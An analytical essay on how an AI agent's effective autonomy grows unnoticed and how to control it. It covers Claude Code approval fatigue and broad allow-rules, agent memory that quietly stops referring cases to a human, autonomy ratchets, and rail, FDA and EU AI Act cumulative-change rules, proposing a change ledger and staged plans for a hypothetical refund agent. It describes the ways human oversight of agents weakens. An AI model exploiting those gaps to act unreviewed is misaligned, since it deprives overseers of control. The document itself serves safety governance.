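People can also give the same agent more freedom without deciding to. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured how long turns lasted, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly.

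Turn lengths climbed steadily, whereas Anthropic would expect them to jump with each release if better models alone had caused the rise. The company therefore suspects that experienced users were building trust and setting more ambitious tasks while the product itself improved. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps.

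Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

There is good evidence that trust explains much of this. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. People had less reason to step in, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. Expert sessions also reached verified success about twice as often, so the people who gave the agent the most freedom tended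 to be those who could direct it well.

Declining attention explains other findings better. In the planted-command experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A single session is too short to build trust that takes months, although 50 harmless prompts do give a tester reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic itself blames "approval fatigue". In March it reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and by August it reported 97%. Either explanation could account for the rise, as could a change in how the company counted.

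Interruptions are only partly reassuring, because users who interrupt Claude aren't necessarily watching for dangerous actions. According to The Decoder, 32% of the reasons users gave for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, people had some form of oversight over 87% of tool calls on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks take more steps, so reviewing every step is less practical, but mistakes in them are probably harder to spot afterwards.

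Trust and inattention can grow together, because someone who trusts an agent has less reason to concentrate. To tell them apart, the retailer could look at which refunds the clerk still checks. If she passes €5 refunds at a glance but opens the order history for every €90 one, she is probably using her experience. She is probably tired if she spends less time on both as the day goes on. Planting wrong refunds of both sizes among her cases would give clearer evidence. The agent's effective autonomy has increased either way. If the clerk's trust is well placed, the retailer may be justified in referring fewer refunds to her once it has assessed the new arrangement, but if she is tired, she needs fewer cases or a better check.

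Users can also run more agents without changing how they handle each one. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Spending is a crude measure, since a costlier model raises it even if the agents do the same work. But researchers are unlikely to have read 62% more output than in September.

### Memory and saved skills

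Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, or save procedures that worked, often called skills, for reuse. Either notes or skills can reduce how often the agent stops, even if the model and its users behave exactly as before.

The refund agent might notice that the clerk has approved eleven claims for broken mugs in a row, store a note that such claims are fine, and stop referring them to her. If she approved the last few because she was tired, the agent is now following a lasting rule based partly on her inattention. The agent might also write a short program that pays forty similar claims at once. It could then do in one action what used to take forty, even though nobody has given it a new tool.

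There is less evidence on this than on new models or users' habits. One comparison shows how much retained information can matter. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which removes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a setup that let the same model keep that reasoning. But someone chose the second setup deliberately, and the memory lasted only for a game, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent changes over months of office work.

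Notes that people write have a similar effect. Claude Code reads a project file called CLAUDE.md in every session, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max*. If a programmer adds "don't ask before running the tests" to that file, the instruction carries into every later session, including those of colleagues who share the file.

Memory is also harder to trace than a model version, which is part of the problem under EU law that Nannini and colleagues raised. The retailer could keep a dated copy of the agent's notes and skills as part of its baseline. Every month, it could run the agent on the same hundred old complaints twice, once with the saved copy and once with the current notes and skills. If the agent refers 30 complaints to a person with the saved copy and 12 with the current version, its memory has made it more autonomous.

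### Measuring behaviour instead of settings

A reassessment trigger based on settings would miss all of these changes. The retailer could instead monitor how the agent and the clerk behave, for example by measuring the time between human contacts, the number of actions per approval and the share of work that nobody reviews.

The table applies them to the refund agent, using invented figures. The first column shows the first month under the compromise, with an eight-hour day. Each of the other columns changes one thing.

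| | First month | New model | Busy season | Clerk stops reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 200 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Referred to the clerk | 60 | 15 | 240 | 60 |
| Minutes between contacts | 8 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| Refunds per referral | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Recorded share without review | 70% | 92.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Refunds nobody really reviews | 140 | 185 | 560 | 200 |

All three measures detect the new model, but none detects that the clerk has stopped reading. They also miss the effect of the busy season, when four times as many refunds go out unreviewed. The time between contacts even falls during that season, which makes it look as if the clerk is supervising more closely.

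Time between contacts is the easiest measure to record, but it depends on how fast the agent works. Business Standard reported that on a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor took 75, although Astra scored higher. A reassessment trigger based on minutes alone could therefore classify the more capable model as less autonomous. Averages can also hide changes in the longest turns, which nearly doubled in Claude Code while the median stayed at 45 seconds. Anthropic could study the longest one in a thousand turns because it had millions. A company with 2,000 turns a month would have only two in that group, so it would do better to review its longest runs individually.

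Counting actions per approval avoids the problem of speed. The nearest published figure comes from Anthropic, which counted about 10 actions for each prompt a user sent, and sometimes over 100. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do, so the measure seems to track who is in charge. But a prompt is an instruction and not necessarily an approval, and the count gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. An agent that saves forty payments as one skill lowers its count but still makes forty payments. The ratio is also undefined when nobody is present, because the number of approvals is zero. Anthropic left this non-interactive use out of its study, although it makes up a substantial share of activity.

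The share of work nobody reviews comes closest to what a safety case relies on, but it depends on what counts as a review. If an approval counts, the recorded share stays at 70% even when a clerk clicks "approve" without reading. The company also has to decide whether an automated check counts. Even with a clear definition, the share can stay constant while the volume of work multiplies.

The last row of the table is the most useful to the retailer because it is a count rather than a share, but the retailer can't get it from logs and has to estimate it by planting wrong refunds. It could count only payments above, say, €20, so that trivial refunds don't dominate the total. If the baseline is 140 a day, it might set the trigger at 170. The new model, the busy season and the inattentive clerk would each push the count above that. A busy season may turn out to be harmless, so when the count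 passes the trigger, someone should first find out why it rose.

A trigger based on behaviour has a drawback whichever measure is used, because a company can assess a change of settings before making it but can measure behaviour only once the agent is at work. New models are a partial exception, since the retailer can run last month's complaints through one before installing it, without paying anything, and count the referrals. For an agent that works for hours at a time, the trial has to last as long as the real sessions, or it will miss the kind of failure that OpenAI found. Changes in the clerk's habits and in the agent's memory appear only in use, so the retailer has to keep measuring them for as long as the agent runs.

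## How do small increases escape reassessment, and how can they be added up?

A company can also widen an agent's autonomy deliberately, in steps that each seem too small to need a new assessment. An autonomy ratchet is a series of such small increases, seldom reversed. It won't trigger any rule based only on the size of the latest change.

Suppose the retailer has assessed the compromise in which its agent pays most refunds alone and refers doubtful ones to the clerk. The agent may pay up to €100 per refund and up to 20 refunds an hour, for eight hours a day. Its exposure, the most it can pay out in a day without anyone's consent, is therefore €16,000. The retailer requires a new safety assessment for any increase of 50% or more.

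### Getting past a 50% trigger

Over a year, the finance department raises the refund limit six times, by 30% each time.

| Rise | New limit | Increase over the previous limit | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €130 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | €169 | 30% | 69% |
| 3 | €220 | 30% | 120% |
| 4 | €286 | 30% | 186% |
| 5 | €371 | 30% | 271% |
| 6 | €483 | 30% | 383% |

After six rises of 30%, the limit is now 4.8 times what the assessors examined (1.3<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4.8), but no single rise reached 50%. If finance had asked for €483 in one step, the rule would have required a new assessment. Comparing each limit with the baseline would have triggered one at the second rise.

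That comparison isn't enough if the increases are in different dimensions. Suppose finance raises the limit by 30% once, the IT team raises the hourly cap by 30%, and the head of customer service extends the agent's day by 30%. Each of them compares the new figure with the baseline and correctly finds an increase of 30%. But the agent can now pay €130 × 26 × 10.4 hours, or €35,152 a day, which is 2.2 times the original exposure (1.3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.2). Adding up the percentages would also understate the change, because three rises of 30% add up to 90%, while the exposure has risen by about 120%.

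Exceptions are a third way to get around the rule. The IT team might raise the hourly cap for a December sale and forget to lower it in January. The next request for an increase then starts from the higher cap. People have little reason to reverse the change, because customers complain when refunds slow down, while a cap that is too high causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong.

A company that raises a limit by 30% and watches the results is being more careful than one that quadruples it overnight. But when small increases add up to a quadrupling, the total increase never gets the examination that a sudden one would.

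### Standing permissions in Claude Code

The best figures on how exceptions accumulate come from programmers' settings files. A Claude Code user who tires of approving a command can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run that kind of command without asking again. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, a company that checked its programmers' settings every quarter would find the share about 13 points higher each time.

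Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have a rule. A programmer may write a Python rule so that the agent can run her tests, but the rule also lets the agent run a Python program it has written that deletes her files.

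Many users go further than writing rules. Anthropic found that 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

These figures are consistent with the ratchet but don't prove it, because they count users and sessions and don't track whether one person's permissions widened step by step. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run in disposable environments where the agent could do little harm. The tester study also found that the prompts people switched off were a weak safeguard.

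Auto mode partly reverses the ratchet, because it sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. For example, a programmer might write a Python rule for one afternoon's work in June and start using auto mode in August. If she switches to manual approval in December to supervise a delicate job closely, the forgotten rule will let the agent run Python programs without her approval or the automated check.

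### How a warning sign becomes normal

The standard used to judge each change can also shift, although the arithmetic is based on a fixed one. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the rocket's manufacturer had come to accept damage to these rings.

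Engineers first found erosion on an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any erosion, but they concluded from their analysis that a margin of safety remained, and the shuttle kept flying. When they found more erosion after later flights, they judged it partly against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own original standard as normal.

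She found that most of those involved had followed the procedures and documented their reasoning, so a company can't prevent the process just by looking for reckless staff. She also found that information about the rings was scattered across the organisation, so few people saw the whole pattern. Similarly, nobody at the retailer sees the limit, the cap and the hours together.

The retailer's safety case might claim that the agent never refunds goods the customer hasn't sent back. One month the agent pays three such refunds, which cost €90 in total, so a manager records them as a known issue. Next quarter there are nine, and the team compares nine with three instead of with zero. Every month without a serious loss makes the practice look safer, although it may only mean that no fraudster has noticed yet.

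Vaughan's idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Most anomalies that organisations tolerate turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped work for every one would get little done. Her account still gives the retailer a reason to write down the original standard, record the faults it tolerates as well as the settings it has changed, and have someone outside the team read these records.

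### Rules that count earlier changes

Railways in the EU have had a rule against the ratchet for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. Unless a country has its own definition of a significant change, a company planning a change that affects safety must judge its significance by six criteria:

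- the credible worst case if the system fails
- how new the change is, to the industry and to the company
- how complex it is
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and step in
- whether the company would be unable to return to the old system
- additionality, which means taking into account recent safety-related changes that the company judged not to be significant.

Under the additionality criterion, the company asks whether all the changes to the same part of the railway together amount to a significant change. It counts changes made since it last put that part through the full risk process, or since the regulation entered into force in May 2013 if it never has. A change therefore still counts even if it was earlier found too small to matter.

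The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, puts additionality first among its criteria for a significant change, because it determines which changes the company judges together. If the company proposes change A and has recently made changes B and C, it applies the other criteria to A + B + C. To avoid an arbitrary time limit, the guidance counts every change since the last full process as recent. It also considers a change likely to be significant if the company can't monitor its effects well enough to intervene, or can't reverse them. Installing monitoring equipment doesn't count as monitoring unless staff have procedures for responding to its warnings.

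If the combined change is significant, the company must analyse and control the hazards, and an independent body must assess how well it has done so. This body can belong to the same company if it is independent enough of the project. If the change is not significant, the company only has to keep a record that justifies its decision. In its advice on organisational changes, the Office of Rail and Road points out that such records matter most when the company has decided against the full process, because someone may need to review that decision after an accident.

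The regulation sets no numerical threshold for significance. The company decides by expert judgement, so a company that wants to avoid the full process can still argue that A + B + C is small. But it must put that argument about the total in writing, and a railway must summarise its decisions on significance in its annual safety report. The rules may change. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) sets out the EU rail agency's case for reviewing this method and several others, and Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, reports that the Commission has presented a draft mandate for the review.

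Under American rules, medical-device manufacturers compare each change with a fixed reference point. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must submit a notification known as a 510(k) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA requires a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Under the FDA's guidance of October 2017, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the version in its most recent cleared 510(k), so the comparison covers the cumulative effect of every change since that clearance. RegDesk, a compliance-software company, lists this cumulative effect among the guidance's main factors.

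Suppose a manufacturer of infusion pumps fits a slightly larger battery, then a faster charger, then a more tightly sealed case, and each change raises the pump's temperature by two degrees. No version is more than two degrees hotter than the one before it, but the third is six degrees hotter than the cleared device, which may be enough to affect the drug inside. A company that updates an AI agent every few weeks could also compare each new version with the last one it assessed, rather than with the previous update, provided it keeps a description of the assessed version.

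The AI Act has no equivalent rule. It compares a change with the first conformity assessment, which helps catch repeated increases in one dimension. But it doesn't expressly require companies to add up updates that were each too small to be a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a "backstop mechanism", a periodic reassessment of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It adds that the Office should weigh the benefit against the extra compliance work.

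The retailer needs both periodic checks and a rule like those for railways and devices. With periodic checks alone, all the small increases could happen before anyone reviewed them. If the retailer checked once a year, it would discover the €483 limit only after the sixth rise. But the railway and device rules depend on someone proposing a change. When the refund agent stops referring complaints because of something in its memory, nobody has proposed a change, so only a check on a fixed date would reveal it.

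### A change ledger for the refund agent

The retailer could combine these methods in a change ledger, a single record of every increase and decrease in the agent's autonomy since its last assessment. The first entry is the baseline. Each later entry gives the change, who approved it, why, when it expires, and the new exposure divided by the baseline exposure. That ratio is the running total:

total = (limit ÷ €100) × (hourly cap ÷ 20) × (hours ÷ 8)

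Here is how a year might look, with a clerk on duty whenever the agent is running.

| Date | Entry | Approved by | Expires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Baseline: €100, 20 an hour, 8 hours | Head of risk | – | 1.00 |
| 3 February | Limit raised to €115 | Finance | No | 1.15 |
| 1 March | Cap raised to 24 an hour for a sale | IT | 31 March | 1.38 |
| 31 March | Cap returns to 20 an hour | Automatic | – | 1.15 |
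| 12 May | Hours extended to 9 | Customer service | No | 1.29 |
| 1 July | Limit raised to €130 | Finance | No | 1.46 |
| 9 September | Request for 10 hours | Customer service | – | 1.63 |

No change in the table is larger than 20%, and no dimension ends up more than 30% above its baseline. But September's request would take the total past 1.5, so the retailer has to reassess the agent before agreeing to it. The head of customer service, who wants one more hour, may find this unfair, but someone's request has to be the one that exceeds the limit, and the assessment will cover all the increases, not only hers.

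On the expiry date, the software restores the old cap, so nobody has to remember to do it. If the retailer wants to keep the higher cap, it has to request it again, and the increase stays in the total. If the March exception had still been in place in May, the extra hour added that month would have brought the total to 1.55 and triggered an assessment four months sooner. Programmers' allow-rules could expire the same way, for example after 30 days, so that a programmer isn't surprised in December by an old rule that still applies.

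The total can't be the only trigger. The retailer should also reassess the agent before any change that would

- bring a single dimension to 1.5 times its baseline, even if another has fallen
- give the agent a new tool or a new kind of data
- let it run with nobody on duty.

If the retailer doubled the limit and halved the hours, the total would stay at 1, but the largest possible wrong refund would double. New tools and unattended hours need their own triggers because they start from zero, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage.

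Once a month, the retailer should also enter what it has measured, including its estimate of how many refunds nobody really reviews. That estimate already has its own trigger of 170 a day, against a baseline of 140. The monthly entry serves as CERRE's periodic check. It should also list the faults the team has decided to tolerate, each next to the safety case claim it contradicts.

One person should keep the ledger, preferably someone who doesn't gain from faster refunds. Only a new assessment resets the total to 1. If a manager could reset it by declaring that the current settings had worked well, small increases could again add up from that level without a reassessment.

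### Cost, thresholds and interactions

Companies will object that the ledger means too many assessments. The FDA met this objection in 2011, when it tried to update its 1997 guidance on changes to devices. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), manufacturers claimed that the new text would increase the number of submissions exponentially, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. The FDA did not replace the 1997 guidance until 2017, and it stressed that the new version was not meant to change policy significantly. This history suggests that a reassessment trigger that companies find intolerable may not last long enough to protect anyone. However, the manufacturers' forecast was never tested, and they were objecting to the guidance as a whole, not specifically to counting accumulated changes.

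For the ledger, it is possible to calculate the largest number of assessments. Each one happens only after exposure has grown by a factor of at least 1.5 since the one before. If exposure keeps rising until it is *G* times its original level, the number of assessments, *k*, must satisfy

1.5<sup>*k*</sup> ≤ *G*

In the first example, *G* is 4.8, which allows at most three assessments, because 1.5<sup>3</sup> is about 3.4 and 1.5<sup>4</sup> is about 5.1. The retailer would carry them out at the second, fourth and sixth rises. Splitting the same growth into 20 smaller steps wouldn't push the number above three, so under the ledger the retailer neither gains nor loses by taking small steps. Exposure that goes up and down could cause more assessments, although the retailer could avoid some by having seasonal changes approved beforehand.

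Assessors can also build on the previous assessment and concentrate on the claims that the changes affect. The retailer only has to write a line in the ledger for anything below the trigger. Delay may be a bigger burden than the work, since the head of customer service has to wait for her extra hour.

The 1.5 threshold may look arbitrary, since an agent at 1.49 isn't meaningfully safer than one at 1.51. Managers will learn to stop just below it, but that is acceptable because exposure then stays below 1.5 times what the assessors examined. Under the old rule, a manager could stay below the threshold every time and still reach 4.8 times that level.

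The number is also easier to defend if it comes from the safety case. Suppose the case includes the claim that the retailer could absorb the loss from the worst possible day, and the finance director puts the limit at €24,000. That is 1.5 times the baseline exposure, so the claim is false if exposure rises above that. An agent that handles medical records would need a different measure and probably a lower figure.

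Public bodies use similar thresholds for money. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2010 on financing the 2010 work programme* (2010), which funded training in food safety, let officials move money between activities without treating the change as substantial, as long as the changes added up to no more than 20% of the maximum budget and did not significantly affect the programme's nature and objective. The ledger could also include a condition about the nature of the changes, so that the keeper could call for an assessment at a total of 1.2 if a change worried her, but could not waive one at 1.6.

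A more serious weakness is that the total measures how much the agent can pay, but not how likely it is to pay wrongly. If a new model made half as many mistakes, exposure could rise to 2.2 times the baseline while the expected loss rose only about 10%. A good reassessment would take the lower error rate into account and might well approve the increase. But the retailer still needs to do the reassessment, because somebody has to check that the rate holds for larger refunds and longer hours.

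Multiplying three numbers also can't show when two changes that are harmless separately are dangerous together. The retailer might let the agent update customers' bank details in April and read incoming email in June. Each new permission would trigger an assessment, but assessors who looked only at email in June could miss that a fraudster can now email the agent, have a customer's bank details changed and receive that customer's refund. The retailer should therefore show its assessors the whole ledger.

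CERRE describes draft EU guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines a substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. The test in the guidance is whether an update opens new routes for an attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The ledger's keeper could usefully apply the same test to each entry in combination with the earlier ones. She would still miss some interactions, especially those that begin in another system. In CERRE's hospital example, a ledger for the ward alarms would have had no entry for the update to the risk score. The refund agent's ledger should at least list the systems that feed the agent, so that the people who run them know whom to tell about changes.

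A running total also needs a sound starting point, which, as CERRE notes, general-purpose agents usually lack. Before starting the total, a company with such an agent has to assess it as it now runs or return to the narrower settings that somebody did assess. If the company instead entered the current settings as 1.00 after its programmers had spent the past year writing allow-rules, the baseline would include a year of unexamined increases.

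## Which increases can be approved in advance?

Under the change ledger, the head of customer service must wait for an assessment before she gets her extra hour. But she may have known in January that she would want it by September. If the retailer can predict which increases it will want, assessors can examine them all at the start and decide what the agent must achieve before each increase takes effect.

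A predetermined change plan records those decisions by listing the later changes a company may make and how it will test each one. The most developed version comes from the American rules on medical devices.

### The FDA's change plans

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers make significant changes to a medical device without a new 510(k) or similar submission if the changes follow a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which illustrates them with hypothetical devices. One example is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

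**The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also explain whether the software will make a change automatically, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.

**The modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the test criteria in advance. For the alarm, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while the share of real emergencies the software detects must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. If the new version fails any criterion, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change.

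The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

As with the infusion pump, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so small losses in accuracy can't add up to a large one.

The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, a company's plan covers retraining ventilator software for a particular group of patients, but the company has to use a different reference standard (the agreed set of correct answers) from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the August 2025 edition treats deviations the same way. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

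Manufacturers have had plans for later modifications approved through all three main routes to the American market, according to Healthcare Dive. An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows a nurse or other non-specialist how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, which a cardiologist interprets. Its maker, Caption Health, had included a plan for later modifications.

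The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators published its own principles on 6 August 2026, although they cover only software.

### Can a plan remove the clinician?

Many useful changes fall outside a plan. If the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because nobody planned how to test it. Manufacturers also need a new submission to use a device on patients outside the intended population or to add a type of camera that the plan didn't mention.

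A manufacturer almost certainly couldn't use a plan to move a device from needing a clinician's confirmation to operating independently. By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and software that helps a clinician decide has a different intended use from software that decides alone. The FDA also believes most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) would be difficult to assess in advance.

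The 2024 guidance has no example in which the only change is removing a clinician's confirmation. The closest example involves software that analyses pictures of skin lesions to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The manufacturer wants to offer a version directly to patients, which would tell them to see a dermatologist if a lesion looked suspicious. The FDA would require a new submission because the change introduces many risks that the plan didn't address. The same reasoning should apply to removing a clinician's confirmation, since that removes the person who catches the software's errors.

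The manufacturer can instead directly seek authorisation for independent operation. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. These figures measure the software alone, unlike a record of clinician-confirmed use.

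### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts planned changes more broadly, because Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 43(4) likewise exempts changes to the system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

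Suppose a recruitment system learns from recruiters' decisions. Its vendor plans for it to adjust its scoring every month but always refer at least 30% of applicants to a person. An adjustment that lowers this share from 40% to 35% is within the plan, but one that lowers it to 25% is not and may be a substantial modification.

Unlike American law, the Act doesn't expressly limit planned changes to one intended use. A vendor could therefore assess its recruitment system from the start under two arrangements, with a recruiter reviewing either every rejection or a sample. If both arrangements meet the Act's requirements and the instructions allow both, a customer could switch from one to the other without a new conformity assessment.

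This gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly. Suppose assessing one arrangement costs €50,000 and each later reassessment costs €30,000. A provider that expects four changes would pay €170,000 in total if it assessed each change separately. If it could assess everything at the start for €100,000, it would save €70,000 and avoid four delays. Its customers would also be less likely to make a substantial modification by accident and take on a provider's duties.

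Planning ahead also has drawbacks. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, a law firm's analysis of draft guidance covering all devices, warns that a plan can make an application more complex, delay the launch and raise questions about disclosing information. Some providers will prefer to sell a narrow product sooner.

A provider might define its assessment more broadly than it tests. For example, it could write that customers may reduce human review over time, and later claim that it had foreseen whatever they did. Article 3(23) doesn't specify how detailed a forecast must be. But CERRE reads Article 43(4) as requiring the provider to have assessed the changes as well as anticipated them, and it would make sense to apply that standard to every planned change. The FDA's guidance links each modification to its own test, which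 suggests a practical way to check whether a provider has met that standard. If it can't identify the test for a change, it hasn't assessed that change.

The two systems also differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it, and can authorise the device without the plan if the plan is inadequate. Under the AI Act, providers of recruitment systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so an authority might see the plan only after something has gone wrong.

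Even a well-tested plan can miss effects on other systems, as when a planned update disrupted the ward alarms in CERRE's hospital example. A plan should therefore list the systems that depend on the one being changed and include them in its tests.

### A three-step plan for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's clerk still approves every refund, as in the original arrangement. The retailer expects to give the agent more autonomy over the coming year, so it asks its assessors to approve three steps in advance. In all three steps, the agent can send refunds only to the customer's original card, and an automated check replaces the clerk for refunds the agent pays alone.

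| Step | What the agent may pay alone | Entry test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to €20, in office hours | The check catches at least 90% of planted wrong refunds up to €20 while the clerk still approves everything | The check catches less than 85% in a monthly test |
| 2 | Up to €100, in office hours | The check catches at least 90% of planted wrong refunds between €20 and €100 | The check catches less than 85%, or staff find over €300 in wrong payments in a week |
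| 3 | Up to €100 at any hour, with at most €2,000 a night | A manager on call halts the agent within 10 minutes in every surprise drill, and the check stops a simulated overnight fraud | The manager misses a call, or the agent reaches the nightly cap |

The figures come from the original safety case where possible. The clerk was supposed to catch 90% of wrong refunds, so her replacement has to do at least as well. With her in place, the maximum expected loss was €60 a day, or €300 over a five-day week. Each test needs enough planted refunds to give a reliable result. A good record at one step isn't enough to move the agent to the next, because a fraudster who ignores €20 refunds may try €100 ones.

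When the agent triggers a stopping rule, the software immediately restores the previous step's settings, without waiting for anyone to agree that there is a problem. Staff can investigate afterwards. If this happens at night, the agent also stops making payments until the office opens. To move back up, the agent has to retake and pass the entry test, and the keeper of the change ledger has to sign off on the result. If the agent is sent back twice from the same step, the plan ends and the retailer needs a new assessment.

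An automatic return to an earlier step works only if someone is available to do the old job. Suppose the agent returns from step 2 to step 1 on a day with 120 refunds above €20. At two minutes each, the clerk needs four hours to review them. If the retailer has given her a different job, customers will wait for their money and managers will be tempted to override the return to step 1. The plan should name the people who will take over the reviews and reserve time in their schedules.

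The plan is void if any of these things happens:

- the vendor or retailer replaces or updates the model
- the agent gets a new tool, a new kind of data or a new task
- someone changes the agent's instructions, its saved notes or the automated check
- customers request more than 400 refunds a day, twice the usual number
- staff discover a kind of fraud that the tests didn't include
- someone skips an entry test or changes its pass mark
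- a year passes.

The clerk then has to approve every refund again, even if the agent had reached step 3, because the evidence for the lower steps may no longer apply either. An agent that writes its own notes would constantly void the plan, so the retailer has to turn that feature off while the plan runs.

Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model but must keep the intended use the same, so it can test each new model against the same standard. The retailer does almost the reverse, keeping the model the same and changing how much the agent does alone. If it changed both at once, it would have trouble telling whether a worse result came from the new model or from removing the clerk.

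If every new model voids the plan, the agent may never reach step 3 when the vendor updates its model every two months and each step takes a month. The retailer could ask the vendor for a fixed version. Otherwise it will need a new assessment for each update, although reusing the planted refunds and the drills should make the work much faster.

The change ledger continues alongside the plan. A planned step doesn't need a new assessment even if it takes the running total past 1.5, because the assessors have already examined it. Any other increase counts toward the total as before, measured from the settings of the agent's current step. For example, the head of customer service can't get the agent's refund limit raised to €120 by calling the increase part of step 2.

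### Does a plan turn a safeguard into a schedule?

Once a company has written down three steps towards removing its clerk, managers may start asking when the agent will reach step 3 instead of whether it should. The finance department might budget for her salary to end in June. By May, everyone would regard the decision as made and see a failed entry test as an obstacle to it.

Managers in that position can keep testing until the agent passes. If an inadequate check has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41). The FDA limits this by allowing a manufacturer to repeat a failed test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The retailer needs a similar rule, and should record every attempt so that assessors can see how many came before the successful one.

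But a company without a plan will probably face the same pressure without a pass mark. Suppose the check catches 84% of wrong refunds in a test just before the December rush. Without a plan, the head of customer service can argue that 84% is good enough, and the rest of the company will want to believe her. If the retailer chose 90% in January, before anyone knew the result or needed the extra capacity, she has to ask openly for a lower standard. OpenAI's stricter requirements for work on Astra would have been easier to trust if the company had written them before it had much to lose from a delay.

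But commercial pressure can also affect the plan itself. A manager who wants the agent to run overnight by summer may propose an easy test in January. Writing the criteria early helps only if someone independent reviews them and any later changes. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that wants to change its plan will generally need a new submission. At the retailer, the head of risk could review the criteria and any changes to them.

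Criteria set early can also become outdated, which is partly why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. The list of voiding conditions and the one-year limit help, but both depend on somebody noticing that circumstances have changed. The keeper of the ledger should therefore be able to halt a step even if the agent has passed its test, but not to approve one if the agent has failed.

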